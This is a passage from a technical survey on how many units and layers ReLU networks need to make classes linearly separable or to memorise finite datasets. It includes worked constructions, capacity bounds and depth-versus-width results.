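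With the growth cancelled, $h$ is eventually constant along almost every ray from the origin. The constants for two neighbouring rays on either side of the plane $x_1=0$ can differ only because of units whose hyperplanes are parallel to that plane, so the jump from negative to positive $x_1$ is the same wherever the plane is crossed. But the jump must be positive where $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign, since the crossing there leads from $S^-$ to $S^+$, and negative where their signs differ. A single hidden layer of any width therefore cannot meet both requirements.

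Nine units in two hidden layers are enough. The first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_r+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_r-1)$ for each of the three coordinates. Their difference minus 1 equals $1$ if $x_r\ge1$ and $-1$ if $x_r\le-1$, so it recovers the sign of the coordinate. Let $T$ be the sum of the three signs. It is $3$ or $-1$ on $S^+$ and $1$ or $-3$ on $S^-$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(T+3)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(T+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(T-1)$, and the output

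$$-1+\mathrm{ReLU}(T+3)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(T+1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(T-1)$$

is $1$ on $S^+$ and $-1$ on $S^-$.

The analogous problem in the plane does not need the extra layer. Four units can compute the function $|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|$, which is at least 2 on the quadrants where the signs agree and at most $-2$ on the others. The argument above does not apply because opposite quadrants share a label.

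The octants are hard for a single layer only because they are infinite. For bounded classes, any positive distance $\delta$ will do, and one hidden layer is enough. The cover condition holds automatically, since a fine enough grid of small cubes covers both classes with finitely many cubes and keeps opposite cubes apart. As for the single layer, let $d^+(x)$ and $d^-(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the two classes. The function

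$$\frac{d^-(x)-d^+(x)}{d^-(x)+d^+(x)}$$

is continuous, equals $1$ on $S^+$ and equals $-1$ on $S^-$. By the universal approximation theorem, a wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed bounded set, here to within $\tfrac12$, and such an approximation has the right sign on both classes with room to spare. The argument gives no useful bound on the width. So for real data, which are always bounded, the case for a second hidden layer has to rest on economy.

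### Separating classes while preserving distances

The two-layer construction for convex covers discards nearly everything about the data. It sends all of $S^-$ to the origin, so its points near the boundary become indistinguishable from those far away. The 2015 construction of An and colleagues avoids this loss by changing distances only within guaranteed limits.

Suppose that the hidden layers never increase distances and that a hyperplane separates their outputs with margin $\mu$. The hyperplane corresponds to a curved boundary in the input space, and every data point is at least $\mu$ from that boundary, because the layers cannot stretch a shorter distance to $\mu$. A limit on how much the layers can shrink distances keeps well-separated inputs from ending up close together. An and colleagues conclude that the linear classifier with the largest margin in the last hidden layer approximately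 achieves the largest margin in the input space, and they argue from this that such networks should generalise well.

The drawback is that the layers must be wide. The first hidden layer needs at least twice as many units as the data have coordinates, and each later layer needs at least twice as many as the layer before it. For images with 784 pixels, the fifth hidden layer would already need at least 25,088 units.

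Doubling a layer's width can limit how much distances shrink. For example, a layer can replace each coordinate $s$ with the pair $(\mathrm{ReLU}(s),\mathrm{ReLU}(-s))$, which bends each axis into an L. Two values with the same sign stay the same distance apart, while two with opposite signs move closer together, so the distance between $-1$ and $1$ falls from $2$ to $\sqrt2$. No distance grows, and none shrinks by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer. These limits still hold if the layer rotates or shifts the data before applying the ReLU, which leaves some freedom to choose weights that bend the data where the classes require it.

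The 2015 result is most naturally read as separating each class from all the others (one-versus-rest), as in the group's 2017 paper. Troost, Seeliger and van Gerven (2018) build on it to bound the number of units that two hidden layers need to separate a collection of finite sets. Their bound holds for every activation function that is increasing, not constant, and levels off as its input becomes more negative, so it is not limited to ReLU.

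### Recursive division

Huang (2022), in *Theoretical Exploration of Solutions of Feedforward ReLU Networks*, cuts any finite dataset into groups, one cut at a time. Each group is all or part of a class and must lie in an open convex polytope (a convex region with flat faces, without its boundary) that contains no points from other groups. If a class does not fit into such a region, one can split it into smaller groups, down to single points if necessary.

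Each division takes three steps.

1. Find a hyperplane that splits the data into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$. In $d$ dimensions, create $d$ slightly tilted copies of it, each with a unit that is on for $D_1$ and off for $D_2$, and another $d$ that are on for $D_2$ and off for $D_1$.
2. Carry both parts forward. The first $d$ units record $D_1$ through an invertible affine map, since all of them are on there, and the other $d$ units are zero. For $D_2$ the roles are reversed. Neither part loses any information, and the two parts now occupy different coordinates.
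3. In the next layer, divide $D_1$ again with new units, and stop $D_2$ from switching these units on.

The third step relies on what Huang calls the interference-avoiding principle. Let $u$ be the output of a unit that is off for $D_1$ and on for $D_2$. A unit in the next layer receives $wu+C$, where $w$ is a weight and $C$ contains the bias and all the other inputs. On $D_1$, $u$ is zero, so $w$ has no effect and one can choose everything else to suit $D_1$. On $D_2$, $u$ is at least some $u_{\min}>0$ and $C$ is at most some positive $C_{\max}$, so any $w$ below $-C_{\max}/u_{\min}$ keeps the next-layer unit off for all of $D_2$.

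Four points on a line are enough to show the whole procedure. Let class A be at $0$ and $3$ and class B at $1$ and $2$, so that no threshold separates them. The groups are $\{0\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$. The first layer splits off the point $3$:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5-x),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.5).$$

The second layer divides the remaining points at $x=0.5$, where $u_1=2$, and carries the point $3$ forward:

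$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-2),\qquad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-u_1-5u_2),\qquad v_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2).$$

| $x$ | Class | $(u_1,u_2)$ | $(v_1,v_2,v_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $(2.5,\,0)$ | $(0.5,\,0,\,0)$ |
| 1 | B | $(1.5,\,0)$ | $(0,\,0.5,\,0)$ |
| 2 | B | $(0.5,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1.5,\,0)$ |
| 3 | A | $(0,\,0.5)$ | $(0,\,0,\,0.5)$ |

Each group lies on its own axis, and the threshold $v_2=\tfrac14$ separates the classes. The weight $-5$ makes $v_2$ zero at $x=3$. Without this weight, $v_2$ would be $2$ there, higher than at either point of class B.

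For any number of classes, the sum of the units that belong to one class's groups is positive on that class and zero on all the others, so the classes are linearly separable one-versus-rest in the last hidden layer. Unlike the construction from convex covers, recursive division also keeps each group intact up to an affine map. For example, the points $1$ and $2$ are still a distance of 1 apart at the end.

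A weakness of Huang's Theorem 5 is that it doesn't specify how large the network must be. It requires only that the depth and widths be "large enough" and that no hidden layer be narrower than the one before. A part that needs dividing takes twice as many units in the next layer, while a part that is passed through undivided takes the same number. In Huang's example, three groups in the plane lead to hidden layers of 4, 6 and 9 units, the last with three units per group so that the network can also fit any linear function on each group. Data with intricate class boundaries need many cuts, and the theorem puts no limit on how many.

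It is unclear whether training would arrive at such weights. Huang hoped that it would, since each step uses only ordinary fully connected layers. But Huang (2022), in *Universal Solutions of Feedforward ReLU Networks for Interpolations*, concedes that the principle needs a particular arrangement of hyperplanes, and that such solutions may be too specially designed for training to find easily.

### The version with narrowing layers

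Recursive division widens the network, whereas an encoder narrows. Huang reconciles the two in Theorem 8 of the paper on autoencoders, which states that an encoder can disentangle a dataset and keep all its points distinct if the data meet what Huang calls the embedding condition. This condition requires the data to lie in a subspace whose dimension $n$ is small compared with the dimension $m$ of the input space.

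The condition reduces the number of units needed. Enclosing a group in a bounded polytope in $m$ dimensions takes at least $m+1$ hyperplanes, but the first layer of an encoder can have at most $m-1$ units. If the data occupy only $n$ dimensions, $n+1$ hyperplanes can be enough. Any hyperplane of the subspace extends to a hyperplane of the full space that gives the same outputs on the data, so the first layer can act on the data as if they were $n$-dimensional, and recursive division proceeds as before.

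This still produces layers that widen, so Huang adds redundant units to the earlier layers until each layer is narrower than the one before. This is harmless because the extra units need not affect the affine maps. If the four points above lay on a line in a 100-dimensional space, recursive division would give hidden layers of 2 and 3 units. Adding two redundant units to the first layer makes the network narrow from 100 to 4 to 3. The width of the final layer depends on the number of polytopes, so a class in many pieces needs a wider encoding than a class in one piece.

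Here the input dimension $m$ must be "large enough", again without a figure. This requirement is odd because the data fix $m$ in advance, and nobody can tell from the theorem whether 784 pixels are enough for a given set of images. Appending zeros to every input can always meet the condition, but that amounts to allowing a first hidden layer of any width. The theorem does show that narrowing layers are no obstacle in principle when the data have few intrinsic dimensions. Like recursive division, it achieves one-versus-rest separation.

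### One class per layer

Chen and Muñoz Ewald give exact network sizes but require a much stronger condition on the data. For $Q$ classes in $\mathbb{R}^M$, with $M\ge Q$, their network has $Q$ hidden layers of width $M$ and a final affine layer. Each hidden layer uses a truncation map to shrink one class to a point and leaves the rest of the data unchanged.

The condition is sequential linear separability. In the simpler form in Chen and Muñoz Ewald's NeurIPS 2025 slides, it must be possible to order the classes and choose a hyperplane $H_j$ for each class $j$, with a point $p_j$ on it, so that $H_j$ separates class $j$ from all later classes and from the points $p_1,\dots,p_{j-1}$. The paper also places $p_j$ on the segment from the mean of class $j$ to the average of all class means.

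The proof goes through the layers in order. Since $H_1$ separates class 1 from everything else, the first layer can use a wide cone with its tip at $p_1$ to move class 1 there. By layer $j$, the earlier classes have become the points $p_1,\dots,p_{j-1}$, the later classes have not moved, and $H_j$ separates class $j$ from all of them. The layer then moves class $j$ to $p_j$. Each layer's weight matrix first undoes the affine part of the layers before it, so that the layer acts on the original coordinates.

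After $Q$ hidden layers, only the $Q$ points $p_1,\dots,p_Q$ remain. Chen and Muñoz Ewald assume that these points are linearly independent, so the final affine layer can map each one exactly to its label, which makes the training error zero. If the labels are one-hot vectors, a threshold of $\tfrac12$ on each output separates each class from the rest.

The order of the classes can decide whether this works. Take three classes in the plane:

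- class 1 at $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$
- class 2 at $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$
- class 3 at $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$

Class 2 cannot go first, because its point $(-1,1)$ lies in the convex hull of the other two classes. By symmetry, neither can class 3. But the line $y=\tfrac12$ separates class 1 from the rest, so a first layer can shrink class 1 to $(0,\tfrac12)$. That removes the two distant points that made the hull so wide. The line $x=-\tfrac12$ now separates class 2 from everything else, and once class 2 has shrunk to a point on it, the line $x=\tfrac12$ does the same for class 3. Only the two orders that begin with class 1 succeed. (Three points in the plane are never linearly independent, but a final layer with a bias only needs them not to lie on one line.)

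The three classes in this example are not linearly separable at the input, so the network does disentangle them in Huang's sense. But they are already argmax-separable there, as is every finite dataset that meets the condition. To see this, for each $j<Q$ let $g_j$ be an affine function that is positive on class $j$ and negative on all later classes. Give class $j$ the score $N^{Q-j}g_j$, and give class $Q$ the score zero. If $N$ is large enough, the highest score always goes to the first class whose $g_j$ is positive, or to class $Q$ if none is, and this is the correct class. The construction therefore turns argmax separability into one-versus-rest separability, but it never separates data that a linear classifier with one score per class would get wrong.

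With two classes, sequential linear separability is the same as linear separability, so the construction does not cover XOR. Some argmax-separable data also fail the condition. With the three wedges of 120 degrees, no line separates any class from the other two, so no class can go first. Chen and Muñoz Ewald suggest that the early layers of a network might lift such data into a space where the condition holds, and that their construction could supply the remaining layers.

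Where it applies, the construction needs few parameters. The cone for each class is described by an angle, a normal vector and a position on a segment, so $Q$ classes take $Q(M+2)$ numbers. Ten classes of 784-pixel images would need 7,860 numbers, which determine the roughly 6.1 million weights of the hidden layers. The count does not depend on the number of training images. If each class fits in a small ball and the balls are far enough apart, the hidden layers can also narrow to width $Q$, and the whole network has $Q(M+Q^2)$ parameters, or 8,840 in this case. However, such clusters are already linearly separable one-versus-rest, so they don't need disentangling.

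According to the slides, these networks generalise well because they do not depend on the size of the dataset. This holds for new points that fall into the same cones as the training points of their class. Whether they do depends on the distribution the data come from, and sequential separability makes no assumption about that distribution.

### A hand-set network for textures

Zhang and colleagues start from an assumption about where the data come from. Their network for textures computes the scattering transform, a fixed sequence of operations that estimates statistics of an image. It passes the image through wavelets, small oscillating filters that each respond to detail at a particular scale and orientation, and takes the absolute value of each response. It can then repeat both steps on the result. Finally, it averages over a large area of the image. A formula determines all of the transform's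 weights, without any training images.

Two one-dimensional "textures" show why these operations can disentangle classes. One class contains every shift of the repeating pattern $+1,-1$, and the other contains every shift of $+1,+1,-1,-1$. The classes are not linearly separable in pixel space because each pattern has a shifted copy that is its negative, so the all-zero image lies in both convex hulls. Subtracting each pixel from its neighbour, taking absolute values and averaging gives $2$ for every image in the first class and $1$ for every image in the second, so a threshold of $1.5$ separates them. Without the absolute values, both averages would be zero.

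Because real textures are random, Zhang and colleagues treat a texture as a stationary random field, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere in the image. A stationary field is a mixture of ergodic ones, for which an average over positions in one very large image converges to the average over all possible images. This justifies the assumption that a single large photograph is enough to estimate the statistics. To check that the chosen statistics capture what matters, they synthesised new images with the same scattering statistics as a reference texture, and the results looked similar to the original.

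Zhang and colleagues put a single linear layer on top that picks the class with the highest score, so they aim for argmax separation. In their model, they assume only that the statistics of different classes lie apart, so whether the network achieves argmax separation must be tested empirically.

In tests on four image collections, training started from the hand-set weights, and a penalty on the distance from them kept the network close to its original design. When training data were very scarce, the fine-tuned network had higher test accuracy than the fixed scattering transform, its own architecture with random initial weights, and another trainable scattering network. On MINC-2500, a collection of photographs of materials and the least texture-like of the four, the other trainable scattering network overtook it as the training set grew.

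## How many units and layers a finite dataset needs

Recursive division does not specify the size of the network, and shrinking one class per layer gives an exact size only for data that are already argmax-separable. For a finite dataset, one can ask how large a network must be to separate $N$ distinct points in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with arbitrary labels from $C$ classes. Theorists call fitting arbitrary labels memorisation. A running example is a dataset of 60,000 images of 784 pixels in ten classes, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits.

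### One hidden layer

One hidden layer with $N$ units is always enough. Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues give a short proof in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). Almost any direction $a$ gives the points different values $z_i=a\cdot x_i$, so we can number the points by increasing $z_i$ and choose thresholds with $b_1<z_1<b_2<z_2<\dots<b_N<z_N$. Unit $j$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x-b_j)$, which is zero for every point before point $j$ and positive from point $j$ onwards. The $N\times N$ matrix of unit outputs is therefore triangular with a positive diagonal, so it is invertible, and some choice of output weights produces any desired outputs. Choosing weights that output $1$ on one class and $-1$ on the others, for each class in turn, gives one-versus-rest separation. With a single output, the network has $2N+d$ parameters, or 120,784 in the example.

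Huang also orders the points, but uses $N(d+1)$ units for any number of classes. For each point, the construction uses a hyperplane with that point on its positive side and all earlier points on its negative side, plus $d$ slightly tilted copies of that hyperplane. The copies let the output match any affine function around the point, which is more than fitting a label requires. In the example, this construction uses 47.1 million units, although 60,000 would be enough.

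Far fewer units are enough when the points are in general position, with at most $d$ of them on any hyperplane. Baum (1988), in *On the Capabilities of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that $\lceil N/d\rceil$ threshold units, which output 1 or 0, can then produce any two-class labelling. In the example that is 77 units. This works because a hyperplane through $d$ of the points misses all the others. Two threshold units can pick out those $d$ points together if their hyperplanes are parallel to this one and lie just on either side of it, and it is enough to pick out the smaller class. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) extended the result to ReLU units and arbitrary real-valued labels, using $4\lceil N/d\rceil$ units.

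Baum's bound reduces the number of units but not the number of parameters. Each of the 77 units reads all 784 pixels, so the network still has about 60,000 parameters, one per image. The bound also assumes general position, which fails for images whose border pixels are always black. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, points out that if all the data lie on a line, the network effectively has a single input.

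### Two or more hidden layers

A second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed from order $N$ to order $\sqrt N$, assuming only that the points are distinct. *Small ReLU Networks Are Powerful Memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that two hidden layers of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ can fit any real-valued labels if $d_1d_2$ is at least about $4N$. The weights in the proof give each data point its own pattern of active units. For 60,000 points, two layers of 492 units are enough. With $C=10$ classes, a third hidden layer of $4C=40$ units turns the single output into one output per class. By the paper's count, the number of connections is about 626,000, compared with 47 million for an ordinary fully connected layer of 60,000 units.

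At the other extreme, *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks* (Hernández and Zuazua, 2024) shows that width 2 is enough to classify $N$ points in $C$ classes, with $2N+4C-1$ hidden layers. The network projects the data onto a line, merges the points of each class, sorts the merged points and moves each one to its label. Width 1 is too narrow because a chain of single units computes a monotone function of one weighted sum $w\cdot x$, so it can separate two classes only if a hyperplane already could.

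A lopsided fold shows how two units can merge points safely. Let $p<q$ be two points of the same class on the line, and choose $c$ between them. The map

$$x\ \mapsto\ (q-c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-x)+(c-p)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)$$

sends both $p$ and $q$ to $(q-c)(c-p)$. Any other pair of points collides for at most one value of $c$, so almost every $c$ keeps the rest apart. Each such layer removes one distinct point, and after $N-C$ layers only one point per class remains. That is fewer layers than in the theorem, but the theorem also delivers each class to a prescribed label, and Hernández and Zuazua do not claim that their depth is minimal.

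With three or more classes, a single final number $z\in\{0,1,\dots,C-1\}$ is argmax-separable but not linearly separable. One more hidden layer, with the $C-1$ units $\mathrm{ReLU}(z),\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1),\dots,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-C+2)$, maps the $C$ labels to the corners of a simplex, where every class is linearly separable from the rest. Hernández and Zuazua instead use vector labels and run one copy of their network in parallel for each coordinate, which requires a total width of $2C$ when there is one output per class.

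Vershynin's theorem applies to almost any architecture of threshold or ReLU units, for two classes of unit vectors that are not too close together. Sparse random layers first make the points nearly orthogonal, and each later unit then handles its own batch of points. The network can fit every labelling if it has at least a constant times $N\log^5N$ connections beyond the second hidden layer and no extremely narrow layer. This bound describes growth rather than practical sizes, since $\log^5N$ is already about 161,000 for 60,000 points. Rajput, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, greatly weakened the dependence on the distance $\delta$ between points. One term in Vershynin's count of units grows like $e^{1/\delta^2}$, and they replaced it with $1/\delta$.

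All of these networks have at least about $N$ parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduces this to about $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, for points in a bounded region that are at least $\delta$ apart, using a network of width 12 and depth about $\sqrt N$. *Memorization Capacity of Deep ReLU Neural Networks Characterized by Width and Depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) extends the construction to a range of widths $W$ and depths $L$.

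| Source | Units | Assumption on the points | Sufficient size | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | Threshold | General position, two classes | $\lceil N/d\rceil$ units | 1 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | General position | $4\lceil N/d\rceil$ units | 1 |
| Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues | ReLU | Distinct | $N$ units, $2N+d$ parameters | 1 |
| Huang | ReLU | Distinct | $N(d+1)$ units | 1 |
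| Yun and colleagues | ReLU | Distinct | $d_1d_2\approx 4N$, plus $4C$ units for $C$ classes | 2, or 3 for $C$ classes |
| Vershynin | Threshold or ReLU | Separated unit vectors, two classes | Order $N\log^5N$ connections | 3 or more |
| Hernández and Zuazua | ReLU | Distinct | Width 2, about $8N$ parameters | $2N+4C-1$ |
| Vardi and colleagues | ReLU | Bounded, at least $\delta$ apart | Width 12, about $\sqrt N$ parameters | About $\sqrt N$ |
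| Yang and Yang | ReLU | In the unit ball, at least $\delta$ apart | $W^2L^2\log W$ of order $N(\log\frac1\delta+\log C)$ | Adjustable |

The sizes for Vardi and colleagues and for Yang and Yang treat $d$ as fixed.

### Why much smaller networks cannot do it

There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points with two classes. A fixed architecture that can fit all of them must have at least $2^N$ distinct parameter settings. If it has $P$ parameters, each stored in $B$ bits, it has at most $2^{PB}$ settings, so $PB\ge N$. With 32-bit parameters, 60,000 points therefore require at least 1,875 parameters. A network with $\sqrt N\approx 245$ parameters needs at least about 245 bits per parameter. Vardi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and show that their construction meets it up to logarithmic factors.

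If the weights can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many networks, but they still produce only finitely many labellings of $N$ fixed points. As long as no unit switches on or off at any data point, the output at each point is a polynomial in the parameters. Its degree is at most $L+1$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers, because each layer multiplies by one more set of weights. Yang and Yang use a version of Warren's lemma, which states that $M$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $P\le M$ variables have at most

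$$2\left(\frac{2eMD}{P}\right)^{P}$$

different combinations of signs. Applying the lemma layer by layer limits the number of labellings. The general result is that $P$ parameters can produce all labellings of at most order $P^2$ points, so memorising $N$ points takes at least order $\sqrt N$ parameters. For networks of depth $L$ the limit is of order $PL\log P$ points. A network with few layers therefore cannot get near $\sqrt N$ parameters, however cleverly one sets its weights.

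This count holds even if one chooses the $N$ points to suit the network. Memorisation requires success on every set of points, which can be much harder. Sontag proved in 1997 that memorising every set of $N$ points in general position takes at least $(N-1)/2$ parameters. The bound of Vardi and colleagues does not contradict this, because they require the points to be at least $\delta$ apart. When $\delta$ shrinks exponentially with $N$, the number of parameters needed is again of order $N$, as Siegel (2026) showed.

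In Yang and Yang's trade-off, the product $WL$ must be about $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, when $\delta$ is not extremely small. The network has about $W^2L$ parameters, or $W\sqrt N$, so doubling the width roughly halves the depth but doubles the number of parameters.

### Twenty units against 1,023

Some labellings show a much larger advantage for depth. Take the $2^L+1$ points $k/2^L$ for $k=0,1,\dots,2^L$, and let the label be the parity of $k$, so that neighbouring points always have different labels. The tent map

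$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

rises from $0$ to $1$ on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to $0$ on the second. It sends $k/2^L$ to $k/2^{L-1}$ if $k\le 2^{L-1}$, and otherwise to $(2^L-k)/2^{L-1}$. Because $k$ and $2^L-k$ are both even or both odd, every point lands on a coarser grid with its parity unchanged. After $L$ applications only the grid $\{0,1\}$ is left, with all even points at $0$ and all odd points at $1$. For $L=3$:

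| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
| $T(x)$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $T(T(x))$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $T(T(T(x)))$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each application takes one hidden layer with two units, since the next affine layer can absorb the weights $2$ and $-4$. The whole network has $2L$ units.

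A single hidden layer with $m$ units has at most $m$ switching points on the line, so its output has at most $m+1$ straight pieces. Each piece crosses a threshold at most once. Alternating labels on $2^L+1$ points require $2^L$ crossings, so $m$ must be at least $2^L-1$. For $L=10$ that is 1,023 units, compared with 20 for the deep network. The bound is nearly exact, because 1,024 units can fit any labels on 1,025 points of a line.

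Most of this saving comes from the second hidden layer. Five applications of $T$ make a zigzag with 32 pieces, which one hidden layer can compute with 32 units. Two such layers in a row compute ten applications with 64 units. Two layers cannot use many fewer units than this, because each unit in the second layer can switch at most once on each piece of the first layer's output. Widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ therefore give at most $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ pieces, so the 1,024 pieces made by ten applications require at least 62 units.

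Depth helps this much only when the same pattern repeats at every scale, and the labels in this example match the fold exactly. Relabelling only the point $1/8$ in the table breaks the construction, because the first layer merges it with $7/8$, which now has a different label. A width-2 network with ten hidden layers and one input has only 61 parameters, far too few to store 1,025 unrelated labels. Random labels are also easier than alternating ones for a single hidden layer, because only about half of neighbouring pairs have different labels.

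Vardi and colleagues nevertheless use a map of this kind for arbitrary labels. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, so repeated tent maps can read the digits one after another. The network first projects the data onto a line, where the points lie at least 2 apart. It then divides the points into about $\sqrt N$ groups and looks up two very long integers for the input's group. One contains the rounded positions of the group's points, and the other their labels in the same order. The remaining layers unpack these integers entry by entry, compare each position with the input, and output the label of the position that matches. The network needs few parameters because each one holds hundreds of labels. Yang and Yang warn that such constructions may be sensitive to numerical errors. The width-2 network of Hernández and Zuazua has many more parameters but ordinary weights,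 whose size grows at most in proportion to $N$ when the range of the data, the number of classes and the minimum distance stay fixed.

### Depth in many dimensions

Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove a separation between networks with one and two hidden layers for high-dimensional inputs. For every large enough dimension $d$, they construct a function and a probability distribution of inputs. A network with two hidden layers can compute the function with a number of units polynomial in $d$. With one hidden layer, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially in $d$. The function depends only on the distance from the origin and oscillates across thin shells. In the two-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate the squares of the coordinates, which sum to the squared distance, and the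 second can produce the oscillation from that sum.

Their theorem concerns the values of a function, whereas disentangling only needs each class to fall on the right side of a hyperplane. Safran and Shamir (2017) show that one hidden layer also needs exponential width to closely approximate the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. But one hidden layer of folding units with random fold directions can separate a ball from a surrounding shell using a number of units proportional to $d$, for any fixed relative gap between the two.

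### Counting pieces instead of points

Real labels are not random, and a class with a simple shape needs far fewer units than its number of points suggests. Troost, Seeliger and van Gerven (2018), in *Generalization of an Upper Bound on the Number of Nodes*, divide one class into $K_1$ parts and the other into $K_2$ parts so that the convex hulls of parts from different classes never meet. Two hidden layers with $K_1K_2$ and $K_1$ units then make the classes linearly separable. Liu and Yang's convex covers use the same layout. If every part is a single point, the bound is worse than $N$, so it helps only when the parts contain many points.

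Troost and colleagues estimate how many parts the zeros and ones in MNIST must be divided into. They project both classes onto the line through their means, set aside the images outside the overlap, and repeat the procedure on the rest. Six parts per class cover more than 12,000 images, so layers of 36 and 6 units should be enough. When they trained networks of this size, the loss came close to zero but didn't reach it, and larger networks did hardly any better. They attribute the remaining loss to imperfect training. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

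Those 42 units are not the minimum. If the same images were in general position, Baum's bound would allow about 17 threshold units, whatever the labels. But Baum's bound grows with the number of images, while the 42 units also classify any new image that falls inside the existing hulls. Counting parts can also overestimate the units needed when the structure is not convex. On the 1,025 alternating points, every part is a single point, so the part-counting bound gives 263,168 units, although 20 are enough.

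Huang shows in *Universal Solutions* that if an open convex polytope with $f$ faces contains one class and no point of the other, then $f-1$ hidden layers of width $d$ can separate them. This keeps the network narrow but does not save units, because a single hidden layer with one unit per face also separates the classes, as in the convex-cover construction. A bounded polytope in 784 dimensions has at least 785 faces, so the single layer would have at least 785 units, and the deep network would have at least 614,656 units over 784 layers.

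*Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023) turns the same idea into a randomised algorithm for two classes. The size of the resulting network depends on the shapes and arrangement of the classes, not on the number of points sampled from them.

### Fitting every point and classifying new ones

The memorisation bounds don't involve test images, so one could object that such networks only memorise. This is true of the smallest constructions. Yang and Yang's network reduces an image to one weighted sum of its pixels and compares that sum with a stored list. If a new image matches no entry, the network outputs 0, which is not the label of any class. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, prove more generally that a memorising network can generalise only if its width is at least the dimension of the data. If the first layer has fewer units than inputs,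 its output doesn't change when the input moves along some direction, and the classes may differ in that direction.

Networks used in practice can also memorise their training data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes. With the correct labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 89.05% on test images. Without data augmentation and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, it still reached 85.75% on test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the network again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the training labels on ImageNet, which has more than one million images,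 when the labels were drawn at random from 1,000 classes.

If a network is large enough to fit random labels on a training set, its size alone does not guarantee that it will generalise. Networks of the same size reached 86% test accuracy when trained on correct labels and 10% when trained on random ones. The training data became perfectly linearly separable in the last hidden layer in both cases, so this separability does not indicate whether a network will generalise either. The experiment does not show that fitting every training point is harmful, because the networks trained on correct labels did so and still generalised well.

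Later work has looked for conditions under which fitting wrong labels is harmless. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, analyse networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on two clusters with a constant fraction of the labels flipped. The trained network fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new points almost as well as possible. The proof requires many more dimensions than training points, which lets the network fit each wrong label through directions that hardly affect any other point. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, find that fitting noisy labels usually does raise the test error of practical networks, but by a limited amount.

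Other work studies the typical network that fits the data, without reference to any training algorithm. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) draw the weights of a large network at random until it happens to fit all the training data. They prove that such a network usually generalises if some much narrower network could have produced the labels. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the narrow network and only weakly on the size of the large one. A much narrower network can almost never produce random labels, because by the counting argument almost all labellings need close to $N$ stored bits. Wilson (2025) similarly argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a trained network can be flexible enough to fit noise and still favour simple solutions when the data allow them, and that long-standing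 generalisation bounds already cover this case.

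## When a narrow network cannot separate the classes

A deep enough ReLU network of width 2 can fit any labels on any finite set of points. This is no longer true when each class is a whole curve or region. For some pairs of classes in $d$ dimensions, no ReLU network of width $d$ can separate the two, whatever its depth, although one more unit per layer would be enough.

### A disc inside a ring

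*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) gives the intuition with an example in which one class is a disc in the plane and the other is a ring around it. Each layer of the network has two tanh units (tanh is a smooth, increasing, S-shaped function). If a layer's weight matrix is invertible, the layer stretches and bends the plane without tearing or folding it. The ring's image still surrounds the disc's image, so no line separates them. If the matrix is not invertible, it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and part of the disc lands on part of the ring. A network with two units per layer therefore cannot separate the classes at any depth, but adding a third unit to a layer can make them separable.

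This argument does not cover ReLU, which is not invertible because it collapses whole regions. Olah also suggested that two linked rings in three dimensions would need a fourth dimension to be separated. Ren and Lim prove the corresponding result for ReLU networks.

### The linking number

Ren and Lim's two interlocked rings are

$$X(t)=(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ 0),\qquad Y(s)=(1+\cos s,\ 0,\ \sin s).$$

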